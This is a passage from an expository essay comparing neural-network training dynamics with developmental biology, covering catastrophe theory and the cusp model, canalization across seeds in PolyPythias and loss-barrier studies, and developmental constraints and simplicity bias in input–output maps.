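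Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore divided the loss by example and by direction in the space of weights. Between two checkpoints, the change in loss that comes from one direction is approximately

slope of the loss in that direction × distance the weights moved in it

They added a correction for curvature and chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply. They then grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

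They tried this on a network with 9 million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss mostly separated them by position but did not isolate carrying. At most 51 percent of the digits in any group involved a carry, compared with 97 percent under the new method. The new method also produced many more groups, which gave it more chances to produce one with a high share, but one of the two most important directions alone produced a group with 90 percent. In a network with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as places where the next word was "to" or "from".

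This is good evidence that a smooth loss can hide separate skills, but weaker evidence that the network learns them in jumps. Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle S-shaped curve has such a moment. In 35.5 percent of the groups, they found breakthroughs after the average loss had flattened, but they found none that late in the groups based on ordinary loss. This shows that some learning starts late, whether or not it is abrupt. For each direction, they also discarded the examples whose loss rose in that direction, nearly half on average, which makes drops easier to find.

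Their addition experiment measured the loss every 20 steps, which resembles Siegler and Jenkins's daily sessions with children. Measuring this often takes a lot of compute for large models, but with less frequent measurements, a skill that develops smoothly over a few hundred steps can seem to appear suddenly between two checkpoints.

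## Can catastrophe theory explain sudden changes in learning?

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how gradual changes in a system's conditions can cause sudden changes in its behaviour. The French mathematician René Thom developed it, partly in response to Waddington's landscape. He studied what happens as such a landscape slowly changes shape, which can make a valley disappear. Psychologists later used his theory to test whether children's thinking changes in jumps.

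### How valleys appear and vanish

Raju and Siggia credit Thom with first linking development to structural stability. A system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations preserve its overall behaviour. The curve *x*³ lacks this property. It is level at *x* = 0, but subtracting a tiny multiple of *x* gives it a peak and a dip, and adding one removes the level point. Embryos develop normally despite small disturbances, so Thom looked for kinds of change that are structurally stable. For landscapes shaped by up to four gradually varying quantities, called control parameters, he found only seven basic forms of such change.

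The best known of the seven is the cusp, which has two control parameters, *a* and *b*:

*V* = *x*⁴/4 − *bx*²/2 − *ax*

The system rests where the slope is zero:

*x*³ − *bx* − *a* = 0

If *b* is zero or negative, this equation has one solution, and the resting state moves smoothly as *a* changes. If *b* is positive, the equation has three solutions over a range of *a*, two at the bottoms of valleys and one at the top of the ridge between them. The range ends where 27*a*² = 4*b*³. For *b* = 3, it runs from *a* = −2 to *a* = 2.

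| *a* (with *b* = 3) | Resting state as *a* rises | Resting state as *a* falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −2 | −2 | jumps from 1 to −2 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | jumps from −1 to 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

As *a* rises, the system stays in the left-hand valley until *a* = 2, where the valley and the ridge beside it meet and vanish. The system then jumps to the right-hand valley. When *a* falls again, the system jumps back only at *a* = −2. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. The other parameter, *b*, sets the size of the jumps. At *b* = 0.75 they are half as large and happen at *a* = 0.25 and *a* = −0.25.

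A system with a lot of random noise may leave its valley before the valley vanishes. In the extreme case, it always moves to the deepest valley. It then switches at *a* = 0 in both directions and shows no hysteresis. Mathematicians call this the Maxwell convention. Under the delay convention, the system stays in its valley until the valley vanishes.

The disappearance of a valley when it meets a ridge is called a saddle-node bifurcation. Waddington's forks look more like a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one valley divides into two. The cusp has a pitchfork at *a* = 0, when *b* rises through zero, but a pitchfork requires perfect symmetry. If *a* is 0.25 instead, a second valley appears some distance from the first when *b* reaches 0.75. The first valley never divides, and a ball in it stays there.

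Raju and Siggia therefore want a strong argument for describing a cell's decision as a pitchfork bifurcation. In their framework, two kinds of bifurcation, the saddle-node and the heteroclinic flip, are enough to turn one typical cell landscape into another. The heteroclinic flip changes which valley a cell enters when it leaves its current state, without creating or removing any valleys. They also note that in 2012 James Ferrell obtained different kinds of bifurcation from simple one-dimensional models of how cells influence one another's fates.

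### Observable signs

Psychologists cannot directly observe any landscape that may underlie a child's answers. In *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, van der Maas and Molenaar (1992) therefore used eight observable signs, called catastrophe flags, that Gilmore had derived from catastrophe theory in 1981.

| Sign | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Bimodality | Scores form two clusters |
| Inaccessibility | Few or no scores fall between the clusters |
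| Sudden jump | A small change in a control parameter causes a large change in behaviour |
| Hysteresis | Behaviour switches at different points as the control parameter rises and falls |
| Divergence | Nearly identical starting points lead to very different behaviour |
| Divergence of linear response | Disturbances have unusually large effects |
| Critical slowing down | The system takes longer to recover from disturbances |
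| Anomalous variance | Behaviour becomes more variable |

The last three can appear before a jump, so they may warn of one. In the cusp with *b* = 3, for example, a small disturbance fades about five times more slowly at *a* = 1.9 than at *a* = 0, because the valley flattens as it nears the point where it vanishes.

Van der Maas and Molenaar wanted to distinguish a real jump from growth that is merely fast. Fast growth can produce some of the signs of a jump. For example, scores can form two clusters because few children are in the middle at any one time. A bifurcation should produce nearly all of the signs together.

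They applied the signs to Piaget's conservation task. In their cusp model, *x* is the share of conservation questions a child answers correctly. The control parameters are the strengths of the child's tendencies to judge by appearances and to reason that the amount stays the same. A child with neither tendency guesses, and one who only judges by appearances scores below chance, because appearances in these questions are misleading. When both tendencies are strong, the model has two stable states, and the child settles on one way of answering instead of mixing the two evenly.

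Much of the evidence for the cusp model came from existing data. Bentler had tested 560 children aged four to eight, and their scores formed a low cluster and a high one. He had expected a third cluster, of children in transition, and took its absence as evidence against stages. In the cusp model, however, intermediate scores should be rare.

### Following children through the change

Van der Maas and Molenaar later put a computerised conservation test in four classrooms (*Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, 1995). They followed 101 children, aged six to ten at the start, through 11 sessions over seven months. Thirty-one children used both correct and incorrect strategies, and 24 of them improved sharply between consecutive sessions, within three weeks. One child switched during a pause of about 30 seconds mid-session.

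The researchers lined up the records of the 24 children at the moment of improvement. A step fitted the combined data better than even a flexible curve. But lining up the records this way favours a step, and van der Maas and Molenaar accept that a smooth acceleration between sessions could look like one.

They also found some of the expected variability. Some children went through a phase of answering "equal" to every question, even when the amounts differed. The 31 children in transition accounted for 15 of the 27 times this happened, and seven of them did it just before they began to answer correctly.

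Hysteresis was harder to find. The experimenters rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and 80 centimetres long, then shortened it again in the same steps. At each length, they asked children whether the sausage weighed the same as an untouched ball. One child said the ball was heavier until the sausage reached 40 centimetres, then said the sausage was heavier, and changed back only when it had shrunk to 10. This delay in switching back is hysteresis, although both answers were wrong. When the experimenters repeated the test, the child switched at a shorter length on the way up than on the way down, the opposite of what the cusp model predicts. Of the 65 children tested, 43 gave only correct answers, and van der Maas and Molenaar regard the results as inconclusive.

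### Children and the balance scale

The balance-scale task has a control parameter that is easier to vary. Children see a scale with weights on pegs on either side and predict which side will go down. Siegler found that younger children compare only the number of weights, a strategy he called Rule I. Children using Rule II also compare the distances from the pivot, but only when both sides have the same number of weights. Only a minority of adolescents and adults use the correct rule, which is to multiply weight by distance.

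Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase Transition from Rule I to Rule II*, looked for five of the signs in the change from Rule I to Rule II. They gave 314 children aged six to ten a paper test of 40 problems, and 302 children an adapted version. In one series of nine problems, both sides always had the same number of weights. The difference in distance increased and then decreased across the series, so a child who had ignored distance might begin to notice it.

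In the first experiment, seven children showed hysteresis. They began to take distance into account as the difference in distance grew, and stopped only after it had shrunk below the level at which they began. Another 26 began to use distance and kept using it to the end. Most of the others followed a single rule throughout. In a control series, the weights changed from black to white and back while the distances stayed the same. No child showed hysteresis, but nine showed a lasting jump, so seeing similar problems repeatedly may explain some of the 26 lasting changes.

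The scores also formed two clusters with relatively few in between. Jansen and van der Maas concluded that four of their five signs were present and strongly supported a discontinuous change. The missing sign was divergence. They treated the number of weights on the scale as the second control parameter and expected five weights on each side to separate the clusters more clearly than one, but the number made no significant difference. The results are therefore better evidence for two stable ways of answering than for this particular cusp.

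### The same test on a neural network

In 1989 James McClelland trained a small neural network on the same task. It had 20 inputs for the numbers of weights and their distances, four intermediate units, and two outputs. Two of the intermediate units received information about weight and the other two about distance. The training data contained all 625 combinations of one to five weights at one to five distances on each side, plus nine extra copies of every problem in which the distances were equal. The copies gave the network more practice with weight than with distance, and it showed Rule I behaviour for a period before moving on to Rule II.

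Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated the simulation and tested it with criteria from catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that parallel distributed processing (PDP) networks could not reproduce the results of similar analyses of children.

McClelland returned to the problem with Anna Schapiro in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task* (2009). They gave the original network Jansen and van der Maas's problems after successive rounds of training. The scores formed two clusters but showed no hysteresis or lasting jump. Neither could have occurred, because the weights were frozen during testing and the network always gave the same answer to the same problem.

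They then made two changes. They added random noise to the intermediate units, and they let the network's attention to weight and distance change during the test. After each answer, the program adjusted attention to bring the outputs closer to the answer the network had just given. For example, outputs of 0.83 for "left" and 0.21 for "right" count as the answer "left", so the program pushed them towards 1 and 0. The extended network produced all four signs found in the children, with roughly similar frequencies:

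| Pattern in the series of nine problems | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Lasting jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Switches at the same distance both ways | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

Schapiro and McClelland argue that their network changes continuously, and that these signs therefore do not prove a discontinuity in children. Most of the network's jumps and hysteresis effects were small, as were many of the children's. But small jumps do not rule out a bifurcation, since the jumps in a cusp can be arbitrarily small. The network's attention mechanism also reinforces whatever answer the network gives, which can create two stable states. An analysis of the network's equations could show whether it does here.

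The children also changed more abruptly than the network. Some scored 1 on a five-problem test, as Rule I predicts, and higher on a similar test later in the session. A score of 4 would indicate Rule II. Of the children who improved, 57 percent had an intermediate score of 2 or 3 on the second test, while 89 percent of the network's improvements were to a 2 or 3. Schapiro and McClelland allow that a few children may switch between explicit rules. They also describe a model by Van Rijn and colleagues that uses distance in an all-or-nothing way and can produce the same three patterns, although nobody had compared its frequencies with the children's in the same detail. The patterns alone are therefore not enough to determine whether a child's sensitivity to distance grows gradually or switches on.

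### Criticism of catastrophe theory

Catastrophe theory became popular in the 1970s, largely because the mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied it in many fields. In one of his examples, fear and rage control whether a dog flees or attacks. A frightened dog needs a lot of provocation before it attacks, but then keeps attacking even after its anger has eased, which is an example of hysteresis. This account is plausible, but Zeeman never tested the model rigorously.

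Zahler and Sussmann published a critique of applications of catastrophe theory in 1977. According to van der Maas and Molenaar, they questioned how much could be deduced from the theory and objected that most of its applications in social science concern behaviour that cannot be measured on a continuous scale. For example, a dog either attacks or flees, so a jump between the two is unsurprising.

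Van der Maas and Molenaar replied that conservation tests are different because their questions vary in difficulty and so give a range of possible scores. Two clusters of scores are therefore a finding, not an artefact of the scale. They agreed that Zeeman's models lacked experimental evidence, and proposed using the catastrophe flags to get it.

This answers the objection about measurement but does not settle how to choose the control parameters. Thom's theorem describes the possible shapes of a transition without identifying what causes it. In 1992 van der Maas and Molenaar chose the strengths of two kinds of strategy as the control parameters. In 1995 they chose cognitive capacity and how misleading the task looks, and said this choice was not fully justified. If researchers can change the control parameters whenever a prediction fails, the cusp model is very hard to refute.

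### Passing a saddle is not a bifurcation

Researchers who study network training set the control parameters themselves, so they do not have to guess them. If the data, the formula for the loss and the training settings all stay the same, the landscape does not change shape. The loss can still drop suddenly when the weights move slowly past a saddle and then speed up, as in the S-shaped learning curves of deep linear networks. The network was already moving downhill before the drop, but too slowly to notice, so the drop does not mean that a valley has vanished.

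Researchers can use checkpoints to test whether a sudden drop in loss came from passing a saddle or from a valley vanishing. Suppose the loss drops while engineers gradually change the learning rate. A researcher can go back to a checkpoint from just before the drop and continue training with the learning rate held constant. If the network was passing a saddle, the loss will still drop. If the drop depended on a valley vanishing, the network should stay where it is, unless random noise carries it over the ridge.

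A penalty on large weights, which engineers often add to the loss, is a simple example of a control parameter. Adding it to the earlier example of a network with two weights gives:

*L* = ½(*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)² + (λ/2)(*w*₁² + *w*₂²)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. For λ between 0 and 1, the landscape has two minima, which differ only in the signs of the weights. As λ rises, they move closer together until they merge at zero when λ = 1, which is a pitchfork bifurcation in reverse. The symmetry is exact because reversing the signs of both weights does not change the output. A pitchfork can therefore occur naturally in a network, although it would need special justification in a cell.

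With three weights, the same penalty produces a sudden jump:

*L* = ½(*w*₁*w*₂*w*₃ − 1)² + (λ/2)(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃²)

At λ = 0.3, the network has a minimum with all three weights at about 0.87 and an output of 0.65. As λ rises to about 0.47, the output falls gradually to 0.25. The minimum then vanishes, and further training takes all the weights to zero. Lowering λ to 0.3 again does not restore the earlier weights, because zero is also a minimum for every positive λ. This tiny network therefore shows hysteresis. Experiments would have to establish whether large networks do too.

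### Other control parameters in training

The learning rate can cause a bifurcation without changing the loss landscape. Near a minimum where the loss is ½*hw*², each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weight *w* by 1 − η*h*. If the curvature *h* is 10, a learning rate of 0.19 multiplies *w* by −0.9, so the weight approaches the minimum from alternating sides. A learning rate of 0.21 multiplies it by −1.1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. The minimum still exists at the higher rate, but it is no longer stable under gradient descent.

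The mixture of training data does change the landscape. To test catastrophe theory, engineers could, for example, slowly increase the share of conversations in a language model's data. The change has to be gradual, because replacing all the data at once would itself explain a sudden change in behaviour.

In the Bayesian theory behind the local learning coefficient (LLC), the control parameter is the amount of data. As the data grows, belief can shift quickly from a simple solution to a more accurate one. This resembles the Maxwell convention, because belief moves to whichever region has the best score. Gradient descent is more like the delay convention, since it can stay in a valley after a better one has appeared elsewhere. The two kinds of learning may therefore switch solutions at different times, or gradient descent may not switch at all.

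The LLC also reflects the degeneracy of the cusp. At *a* = *b* = 0, where one valley is about to become two, the landscape is *x*⁴/4 and its LLC is ¼, compared with ½ for an ordinary valley. The lower value means the landscape is more degenerate. Hoogland and colleagues cite Thom and Waddington for the idea that degeneracy can produce stages, but note that they themselves follow changes in degeneracy throughout a stage, whereas bifurcation theory is more concerned with degeneracy at the boundaries. They also cite work on small networks in which both Bayesian inference and gradient descent changed rapidly from one way of encoding the data to another. This is some evidence that the theory is relevant to training, though rapid change alone does not show that a valley has vanished.

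In a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, the weights can be the control parameters. Take a single unit that updates its activity *x* by the rule

new *x* = tanh(*wx* + input)

Gradient descent changes the weight *w*, so *w* is part of the state during training. While the network processes an input, *w* stays fixed and the unit's activity *x* is the state. With no input and *w* between 0 and 1, the activity always fades to zero. When *w* rises above 1, zero becomes unstable and two stable states appear, one positive and one negative. At *w* = 1.5, these are about 0.86 and −0.86, and an input of 0.5 lasting five steps moves the unit from the negative state into the range of the positive one, where it remains after the input stops. A smooth change in one weight during training can thus give the unit a memory it did not have before.

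## Do separate training runs arrive at the same result?

Members of a species grow into much the same form even though their genes and environments differ. In a 1942 article in *Nature*, Waddington argued that natural selection adjusts development so that it reaches one definite result despite minor variations along the way. He called this property canalization. Training runs also vary from one seed to the next. Whether they reach the same result depends on what varies and on which features of the finished networks researchers compare.

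### A heat shock that became unnecessary

Some animals are born with features that look like responses to experience. Ostriches, for example, hatch with calluses on the parts of the body they will later rest on. *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* describes the 1942 article as an attempt to explain such cases with established genetics, without assuming that animals pass on changes acquired during their lives. Waddington suggested that if selection favours a response to some condition, its development may become so strongly canalized that the response appears even without the condition. He later named this genetic assimilation.

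In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) tested the idea on fruit flies. He heated pupae just under a day old to 40°C for four hours. Some of the adults had a gap in a small vein that crosses the wing, or lacked the vein, which never happened in the original stock without the heat. He then bred one line only from affected flies and another only from unaffected ones. Over 23 generations, the share of heated flies with the defect rose from 34 to 97 percent in the first line, partly because he timed the shocks better from the fifth generation on. In the second line, the share fell to about 7 percent, rose to 27 and then fell to 14, which he found hard to explain.

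He also left some pupae of the first line unheated. None developed the defect until generation 14, and by generation 16 between 1 and 2 percent did. He bred from these flies and obtained four lines in which 67 to 95 percent had the defect at a normal 25°C. Crosses showed that many genes contributed. Waddington thought the original stock already contained these genetic differences, because selection worked immediately and new mutations would have had to arise in many flies at once. Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues later repeated the experiment with modern sequencing and found that new mutations can also drive the effect, according to Genes to Genomes.

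The experiment does not prove that the flies evolved a new canalized path. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* gives a simpler explanation, that a fly develops the defect if it makes more than a threshold amount of some substance, and heat lowers the threshold. Suppose the amount varies between flies in a bell curve, and the normal threshold is 3.6 standard deviations above the average. About one fly in 6,000 then has the defect. If heat lowers the threshold to 0.4 standard deviations above the average, 34 percent have it. If selection then raises the average amount by 1.45 standard deviations, the defect appears in 85 percent of heated flies and 1.6 percent of unheated ones. These figures are very close to what Waddington saw in generation 16.

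Development also buffered the new defect poorly. In one of the four lines, 98 percent of the flies eventually had it, but its severity ranged across all four of Waddington's grades. His results are therefore better evidence that normal development hides genetic differences than that selection canalized the defect.

### Robustness without a target

Natural selection easily explains robustness to heat or cold, but robustness to mutations is harder to explain, according to *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks*. In 2002 Mark Siegal and Aviv Bergman used a computer model to investigate whether such robustness needs selection for a particular form at all. According to Stanford University, this question puzzled them more than the genetic switches at Waddington's forks.

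In their model, each gene's activity depends on the activity of the others:

new *s*ᵢ = *f*( Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ )

Here *s*ⱼ is the activity of gene *j*, *w*ᵢⱼ is its effect on gene *i*, and *f* is an S-shaped function that limits the result to a fixed range. A simulated embryo starts from a given pattern of activity and repeats this update. Some networks settle into a steady pattern and others never do. For example, if two genes strongly activate each other, both can stay on. If the first activates the second and the second represses the first, they can switch on and off forever.

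In Siegal and Bergman's simulations, embryos whose gene activity never settled into a steady pattern left no offspring. Selection also favoured one particular final pattern in some simulations but not others. Even when it favoured no particular pattern, mutations came to change the final pattern less often, and networks with more connections between genes became more robust. One likely reason is that a gene with a strongly positive total input stays on when a mutation alters one of its connections, and such genes also help a network to settle. Siegal and Bergman concluded that canalization may be an unavoidable consequence of complex development. Their simulated embryos had no cells or tissues, so the model shows that robustness can arise this way, but not how it arose in flies.

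### How to measure canalization

Dworkin (2005) found little or no consensus on how to define canalization. Biologists often distinguish three kinds of robustness (Pélabon et al., 2010). Genetic canalization buffers against differences in genes, environmental canalization against differences in conditions, and developmental stability against random accidents within one individual. An organism could have one of these without the others.

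Even in simple models, measures of canalization disagree. Kadelka (2026), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, reviews models in which each gene is either on or off. One definition, which goes back to Stuart Kauffman, calls a rule canalizing if a single input can decide the outcome whatever the other inputs are. Consider two rules for a gene with five inputs:

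- Rule A turns the gene on if input 1 is on, or if an odd number of the other four are on.
- Rule B turns the gene on if at least two of the five inputs are on.

Only Rule A is canalizing by this definition, because input 1 can decide its outcome alone. But if all combinations of inputs are equally likely, flipping one input changes the outcome half the time under Rule A and a quarter of the time under Rule B. Kadelka notes that two newer measures also rank Rule B as more canalized.

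Biologists do not know which measure best predicts how well real organisms buffer disturbances. Published models contain many canalizing rules, but some researchers assume these rules when building a model, which may exaggerate how common they are. The origin of canalization is also unsettled. Kadelka lists three possible explanations: selection for robustness, selection for the capacity to adapt later, and a natural tendency of gene regulation chemistry to produce canalizing rules.

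### Fifty language models

For neural networks, researchers likewise have to say what a training run is robust to. They can test it by changing the initial weights, disturbing the run partway through, or changing the data. Researchers don't expect a network to be robust to a large change in data, so most robustness experiments keep the data fixed.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) describe what may be the most extensive public set of repeated language-model runs with frequent checkpoints. They extended Pythia, an existing family of models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each of the 50 runs lasted 143,000 steps and used the same collection of English text. The seed determined both the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and joined into training sequences, so comparing these runs cannot separate the effect of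 the initial weights from that of data order.

The runs developed on much the same schedule. Models began to give non-random answers at about step 1,000. The grammatical information researchers could read from the models' internal activity levelled off by about step 10,000, and the models settled on their final answers over roughly the next 90,000 steps. Final accuracy was also similar across seeds for each model size, except in two runs of the largest model.

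Van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and spread, and fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. In 48 runs, the networks went through the states without going back. The other two runs entered the third state too early, never made the normal move to the fourth, and later returned to earlier states. Their loss jumped and their accuracy fell. In Waddington's terms, these two runs left the valley that the others followed. The weight statistics changed before accuracy did, but they are not yet a useful early warning, because van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably.

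### The same score with different answers

Two models can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore compared the answers that each run gave to multiple-choice questions with those of the run with seed 0. They used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If there are four options and both models choose each one equally often, chance agreement is 25 percent, so a κ of 0.5 means the two models give the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions.

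Agreement between the models also depends on their accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly, have no tendency to get the same ones right, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. They will agree on 65 percent of their answers, which gives a κ of 0.54. If they are 60 percent accurate, κ falls to 0.22. A κ of 0.5 is therefore much stronger evidence that models share strengths and weaknesses when their accuracy is low.

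Agreement between the runs peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all gave the same poor answers at that point. The runs then became less alike as they learned more, whereas canalized development should bring disturbed individuals back towards one another.

Some abilities may appear with only some seeds, like long addition in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. An average over good and bad runs describes hardly any of them, and a small number of runs can miss an ability. Ten runs will all lack an ability about 11 percent of the time if one seed in five produces it, and about 60 percent of the time if one seed in twenty does.

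Training ten seeds is expensive at larger sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with 7 billion weights each, which Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024, but the intermediate checkpoints were not public. PolyPythias stops at 410 million weights, so it is weak evidence about whether separate runs of today's far larger models would produce more similar results.

### Similar information in different arrangements

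The models in PolyPythias also carried similar information internally. Van der Wal and colleagues used seven kinds of probe, small classifiers trained to predict a specific property from a network's internal activity. These properties included a word's part of speech, whether a name refers to a person or a place, and the sentiment of a sentence. The probes' scores varied little between seeds.

But a probe can succeed on two networks that arrange the same information differently. Suppose one network represents item 1 by the activity (1, 0) in two internal units and item 2 by (0, 1), while a second network uses (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The two items look unrelated in the first network and almost identical in the second. The second network can still give the same outputs as the first if its next layer multiplies the small difference by ten.

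Braun and colleagues showed that linear networks have this freedom, but they also found that requiring robustness to noise can remove it. Noise in the input favours neither network in the example, because both turn a given input into the same output, but noise in the weights favours the first. If a disturbed weight shifts the second unit's activity by 0.01, the second network's output can change by 0.1, ten times as much as the first network's. Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights therefore need representations that reflect the task. Separate runs could arrive at similar representations because training favours robust solutions, even if other representations would fit the data equally well.

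Separate runs can also use different components for the same job, as Wang and colleagues' four runs did with attention heads.

### What "the same weights" means

Comparing the weights of two runs one by one would be misleading, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If we swap two units and move all their connections with them, the network computes the same function. A layer of ten units can be rearranged in more than 3.6 million ways. Two runs could therefore find the same solution but appear to have completely different weights.

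Researchers often ask instead whether two networks lie in the same low region of the loss landscape. They move in a straight line from the weights of one network, A, to those of the other, B, and measure how far the loss rises above what the two ends would lead one to expect. The loss barrier is the largest value, over all mixtures α between 0 and 1, of

loss(α*A* + (1 − α)*B*) − α loss(*A*) − (1 − α) loss(*B*)

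In the earlier example of a network with two middle units, the loss was (*w*₁*w*₂ + *v*₁*v*₂ − 1)². Suppose network A has weights of 1 in its first unit (*w*₁ and *w*₂) and 0 in its second (*v*₁ and *v*₂), and network B has the reverse. Both have a loss of 0. Halfway between them, all four weights are 0.5, so the loss is (0.25 + 0.25 − 1)² = 0.25. This is the highest loss on the straight line between A and B, so the barrier is 0.25. But A and B differ only in the order of their units, so swapping B's units makes it identical to A and removes the barrier.

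Since a low path may still curve around it, a barrier shows only that the two networks do not share a simple bowl-shaped region.

### One changed weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used loss barriers to find out when a disturbance matters. They trained a network for a while, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order, with all other randomness fixed, so any difference at the end must have come from the disturbance. The method resembles Waddington's heat shock, since the researchers choose the strength and timing of the disturbance. According to *Evolution of phenocopying in a dynamical model of developmental trajectories*, biologists' computer simulations more often test how well the final form withstands mutations.

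In networks trained to classify small photographs, a disturbance at the start of training only 0.01 percent as large as the initial weights produced large barriers, and so did changing a single weight. Half a percent of the way through training, the same disturbances produced much smaller barriers. After the halfway point, only disturbances about 10 percent as large as the initial weights produced any barrier.

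A late disturbance has less time to grow, which may partly explain why the second half of training looks so stable. This cannot explain the early change, because a run disturbed after 0.5 percent of training still has 99.5 percent left. The learning rate was also still rising at that point, so a falling learning rate cannot explain the change either, and the networks themselves must have become less sensitive.

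Reordering the units did not lower the barriers. A better order might exist, since finding the best one is hard, but the same technique does lower barriers between networks that start from entirely different weights. The copies' internal activity also differed more after earlier and larger disturbances. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had learned different functions, although their accuracy was similar. Despite the name "butterfly effect", neither the barriers nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially during training, whereas both would in the simplest model of a chaotic system.

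This early sensitivity depends partly on engineers' choices. Networks were more stable when they were wider and shallower, or when they were trained with larger batches or a slower initial rise in the learning rate. Combining a wide, shallow network with a slower rise helped further but did not eliminate the sensitivity.

Networks already trained on one task were much more stable when they started on another, but more prior training did not always help. On two of five tasks, the checkpoint of the language model BERT with the most prior training produced the largest barriers. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar loss of stability in OLMo, a larger language model that they trained further on mathematics problems. In Waddington's picture, development becomes steadily more committed to its valley, and these language models are an exception.

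### Where the agreement comes from

Embryos are robust because they inherited their genes from ancestors that survived by developing successfully despite mutations and bad conditions. Two training runs have no such ancestry, and may reach the same result simply because they share the same text, architecture and training settings.

The timing of the learning phases suggests that architecture is not the whole explanation. Van der Wal and colleagues note that similar phases occur in BERT-type models and even in LSTMs, an older kind of language network with a very different design. The statistics of language may be the shared cause, and the training schedule may also contribute. In PolyPythias, the models' internal representations changed fastest at about step 2,000, when the learning rate peaked, and then changed more slowly as it fell. Training the same models on a different schedule would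 show which phases shift with the schedule.

Networks may have something like a history of selection, because engineers keep architectures and settings that train reliably and abandon the ones that fail. Siegal and Bergman's simulations similarly removed embryos whose gene expression never settled, and the populations became robust to mutations even though robustness was not itself selected for. It is an open question whether engineers' choices have had similar side effects.

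The comparison also depends on which result is compared. Most runs are well canalized in overall accuracy, but only moderately so in their answers to individual questions. Changing one weight at the start is enough to send two runs to different regions of the loss landscape. Driesch found that sea urchin embryos could recover from drastic interference at the two-cell stage, whereas networks are least able to return to their original path at the very beginning of training.

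## Which solutions can training reach, and which does it rarely find?

Separate training runs may resemble one another partly because other solutions are hard to reach. Biologists explain some of the regularity of living things in a similar way. In 1985 John Maynard Smith, Pere Alberch, David Raup and six others described developmental constraints, which are limits or biases that embryonic development places on the forms a species can produce. Natural selection acts only on forms that arise, so a form may be missing because development never produces it, even if it would have survived.

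### Missing toes and missing shells

In the 1980s Alberch and Emily Gale treated the developing hind feet of amphibians with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing. The feet formed from fewer cells and often lacked toes. Salamanders tended to lose toes from the outer side of the foot, while frogs lost the innermost toe first. In both animals, the toes that normally form last were lost first. Wild species that have evolved fewer toes usually lack the same ones, which suggests that development influenced which toes evolution removed.

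Alberch later argued that severe malformations are especially good evidence that development limits variation, because selection eliminates the animals that have them and so cannot have favoured them. The same types of malformation recur, often in distantly related species, whereas they should be endlessly varied if development could vary in any direction.

In the 1960s, Raup compared real shells with those that a simple growth rule could produce. He treated a shell as a tube that widens as it coils around an axis. Three numbers describe most of its shape: how much the tube widens with each turn, how far it lies from the axis, and how fast it moves along the axis. Raup had a computer draw shells for many combinations of these numbers and found that real species occupied only a small part of the range.

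A region of Raup's diagram might be empty because no animal can grow those shells, or because animals with such shells arose and then died out when the shells broke easily or slowed them down. The diagram doesn't show which. To find out, biologists have to examine variation before selection acts on it, as Alberch and Gale did.

Many evolutionary biologists have thought that when a form is missing from nature, selection is usually the reason. Erden and Faltings (2025) note in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that the Modern Synthesis, the dominant theory of evolution in the twentieth century, largely leaves out the internal processes of development. Its supporters can point to breeding experiments, which have changed most traits that vary. In 2002, Patrícia Beldade and colleagues started with butterflies whose two wing eyespots normally grow larger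 or smaller together, and soon bred some with one large eyespot and one small one. When researchers later tried to change the colours of the two eyespots in opposite directions, they had very little success. Biologists may therefore have to settle trait by trait whether development limits evolution.

### Why random inputs give simple outputs

Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code* that the genome doesn't contain enough information to specify every cell in the body. Instead, it influences the processes that build the body. Development can therefore be treated as a map from genomes to forms, just as a network's architecture gives a map from weights to functions. In both maps, a great many inputs lead to the same output.

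*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) argues that many input–output maps, given random inputs, produce simple outputs far more often than complex ones. The reason is similar to what happens when a monkey types computer programs at random. The monkey is extremely unlikely to type "01" 500 times in a row, but it needs only about 20 correct characters to type a program that prints that string. A disordered string of the same length has no comparably short program.

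They express this as an upper limit on how common an output can be:

*P*(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*x*) − *b*)

- *P*(*x*) is the probability that a random input produces the output *x*.
- *K*(*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it.
- *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the map but not on *x*. The value of *a* is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the complexity of the most complex one. Without other information, *b* is taken to be 0.

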